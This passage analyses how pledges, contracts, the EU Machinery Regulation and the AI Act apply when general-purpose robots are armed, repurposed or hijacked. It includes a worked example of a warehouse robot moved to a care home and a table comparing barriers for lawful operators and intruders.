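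The letter, reproduced in I-Connect007's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), is also evidence against the fixed-function claim. It describes the new robots as "more accessible, easier to operate, more autonomous, affordable, and adaptable" than earlier ones. Videos had already shown users' unauthorised modifications to Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, according to Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*.

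The pledge commits the signatories but not their customers. The signatories said they would review customers' intended uses where possible and explore technical features that reduce the risk. Robotics & Automation News' *Open letter* reports that they also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, so they evidently did not expect the pledge to be enough.

Armed robot dogs have continued to appear. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) includes an update, dated 1 December, about a Chinese company's robot dog that has a machine gun on its back and that a drone can drop into place. In May 2024, Chinese soldiers showed a robot dog with a rifle during a joint exercise with Cambodia. Neither case proves that a signatory broke its promise, because the update does not name the company, and a photograph of an armed robot does not show who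 sold it or who fitted the weapon.

A sales contract gives a maker more power than a pledge, but mainly over the first buyer. It can forbid arming the robot and require the buyer to impose the same condition on anyone who buys it later. If the buyer resells the robot without that condition, the maker can usually sue the buyer but not the new owner, who never agreed to it. The details vary between countries.

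The maker can still refuse to give the new owner updates, spare parts or a cloud account, or it can deactivate the robot. These measures work only if the robot depends on the maker. Someone who steers a robot dog with its handheld controller may not need the cloud account for months. Open Robotics has even less control, because anyone can download and use ROS, the robot software it is mainly known for, under an open-source licence.

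### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers most industrial and professional robots. It excludes weapons, machines specially designed for military or police use, research machines for temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The last exclusion probably covers most robot vacuums.

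Its section on protection against corruption, meaning altered or damaged software and data, has four main requirements:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation.
- The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate alteration.
- The machine must be able to show which safety-related software it has installed.
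- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

The text requires adequate protection but does not prescribe digital signatures or secure boot. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by outsiders. After UniPwn, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a Bluetooth attack was unforeseeable.

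Robots that learn or change their own behaviour must not perform actions beyond their "defined task and movement space". This rule suits a welding arm better than a robot that accepts any request in ordinary language. Generalist's robot removed a sheet of paper from a bowl to put a block inside, and whether that went beyond its defined task depends on how broadly the maker had defined it. A maker can define the task as "household work", which permits almost any action, but it must then assess the risks of all those actions.

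The Regulation also determines when someone who changes a machine takes on its maker's duties. A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
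4. It requires either a guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Because of the fourth condition, a dangerous new function is not always a substantial modification. If an owner fits a robot arm with a knife and a plain fixed fence is enough to protect people, the safety control system can stay as it was. The change is then probably not a substantial modification, even though it creates a new hazard.

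A person or company that makes such a change must assess the risks, carry out the required conformity assessment and declare, on their sole responsibility, that the machine complies. They can do the conformity assessment themselves for most machines, but must involve an outside body if the machine relies on self-evolving machine learning for a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. Importers and distributors face a lower threshold, since they take on the manufacturer's duties if their change might affect the machine's compliance.

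Member states set the penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious infringements, and must notify the European Commission of them by 20 October 2026. The risk to an operator who ignores the rules will therefore depend on the country.

### The AI Act's rule on changed purpose

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act seems to suit repurposed robots better. Under it, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the duties of its provider, the company that originally put it on the market. This test depends on what the system is for, whether or not the change calls for new guards.

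In July 2026, however, the European Union amended the AI Act so that it largely no longer applies directly to machinery. If an AI system is high-risk because it is a machine or a safety component of one, only a few articles of the Act now apply to it, and Article 25 is not among them. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the Act.

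The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, concludes that the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". That is fair for the technical requirements, but Article 25 is also missing from the list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over. Unless the Commission goes further, the narrower test for substantial modification will determine who is responsible for a repurposed robot.

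Article 25 still applies if the robot's new purpose is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes recognising people's emotions. The obligations for these uses start on 2 December 2027. Under Article 25, the original provider has to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

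### A warehouse robot in a care home

Suppose a company buys a wheeled robot with two arms in February 2027 to move crates in a warehouse. The robot weighs 120 kilograms, lifts 15 kilograms and drives at up to 1.5 metres per second. A year later, the company moves it to a care home it also owns, where the staff want it to deliver meals and later to support residents while they stand up.

The home first needs a new risk assessment. ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot safety standard on integration, ties the assessment to a particular application. The warehouse's assessment assumed trained adults who could step aside. Residents may be frail, may not hear a warning, or may be lying on the floor after a fall. The standard is also written for industrial settings, so the home should also consult the standard for personal care robots.

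Carrying 10 kilograms of trays, the robot has 146 joules of kinetic energy at full speed and 16 joules at half a metre per second. If the maker's manual provides for the lower speed, choosing it is not a substantial modification, because the maker foresaw it.

If the robot's scanner detects ankles at a height of 20 centimetres, it may miss the outstretched arm of someone on the floor. Adding a sensor that can stop the robot means modifying the safety control system. If the maker did not plan for this, and the home has also loaded new software for its meal rounds, the home has probably made a substantial modification. Leaving the sensor out would not avoid this, because the test is whether the change requires one.

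Supporting residents is a clearer case. Suppose a 120-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.3 metres from the edge of its base and holds its grippers 0.6 metres beyond that edge. It tips over when the load on the grippers exceeds 120 × 0.3/0.6 = 60 kilograms, so a 70-kilogram resident who leaned on it fully could pull it over, even if its arms could carry the weight. The home would need a wider base or a counterweight, as well as stronger arms. These are measures for stability and strength, so the home would legally become the manufacturer. A robot supplied to compensate for a disability may also count as a medical device, which brings in another set of rules.

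If the home adapted the robot's person-detection software to judge from residents' faces whether they are sad or anxious, the AI system would have a purpose on the high-risk list, even though the change involves no new guard and no problem of balance. The home would become the system's provider under Article 25. The Act also bans most emotion recognition in the workplace, so the software would have to exclude the staff.

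If the home only moves the robot, this may not count as a modification, even though the danger has changed. The home's ordinary duties towards its employees and residents then have to cover the changed danger.

### An intruder in the same care home

Locks, licences and legal duties affect intruders very differently from people who change a robot's function lawfully. An intruder who wants the robot to spy on residents or push someone over will ignore the legal duty to file a declaration of conformity.

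| Barrier | What it means for the care home | What it means for an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and secure start-up | It needs the maker's help to change protected software | They need a flaw in the genuine software or the maker's secret key |
| Paid functions | It pays or does without | Root access may be enough to enable them |
| Remote deactivation | It depends on the maker staying in business | They may block the command or use it to stop the robot |
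| Contract or pledge | It risks a lawsuit or the loss of updates | Nothing |
| Machinery Regulation | It may take on the maker's duties | They face whatever protection the maker had to build in |
| Separate, hard-wired safety limits | It needs a technician and a new assessment | They usually have to reach the robot in person |

Locks and rules are a barrier to changing a robot's function for a company that could lose its insurance or its licence to run a care home. An intruder has only the technical locks to get past, and several documented robots had locks that were easy to bypass. Criminal law can punish the intruder, but only if the police can identify and reach them.

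The Machinery Regulation can make intrusions harder by forcing makers to build better locks, but it will take years to affect most robots in use. Dealers may keep selling machines that entered the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. The regulation's exemptions leave further gaps. IEEE Spectrum reports that Makris was worried because police in Nottinghamshire, UK, had begun testing a Unitree Go2 that was vulnerable to UniPwn. He tried to warn them before publishing the flaw and says they ignored him. Unitree's pledge and the force's own policies could restrict how officers used the robot, but not what an outsider did after taking it over.

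An employee with legitimate access, such as a technician who has the maker's service password, can install a new function without breaking any lock and may not care about the home's legal duties. The evidence that the Regulation requires machines to collect is most useful against employees, because they can be identified and could lose their jobs. It helps only if somebody reads it and the robot stores it where the technician cannot erase it.
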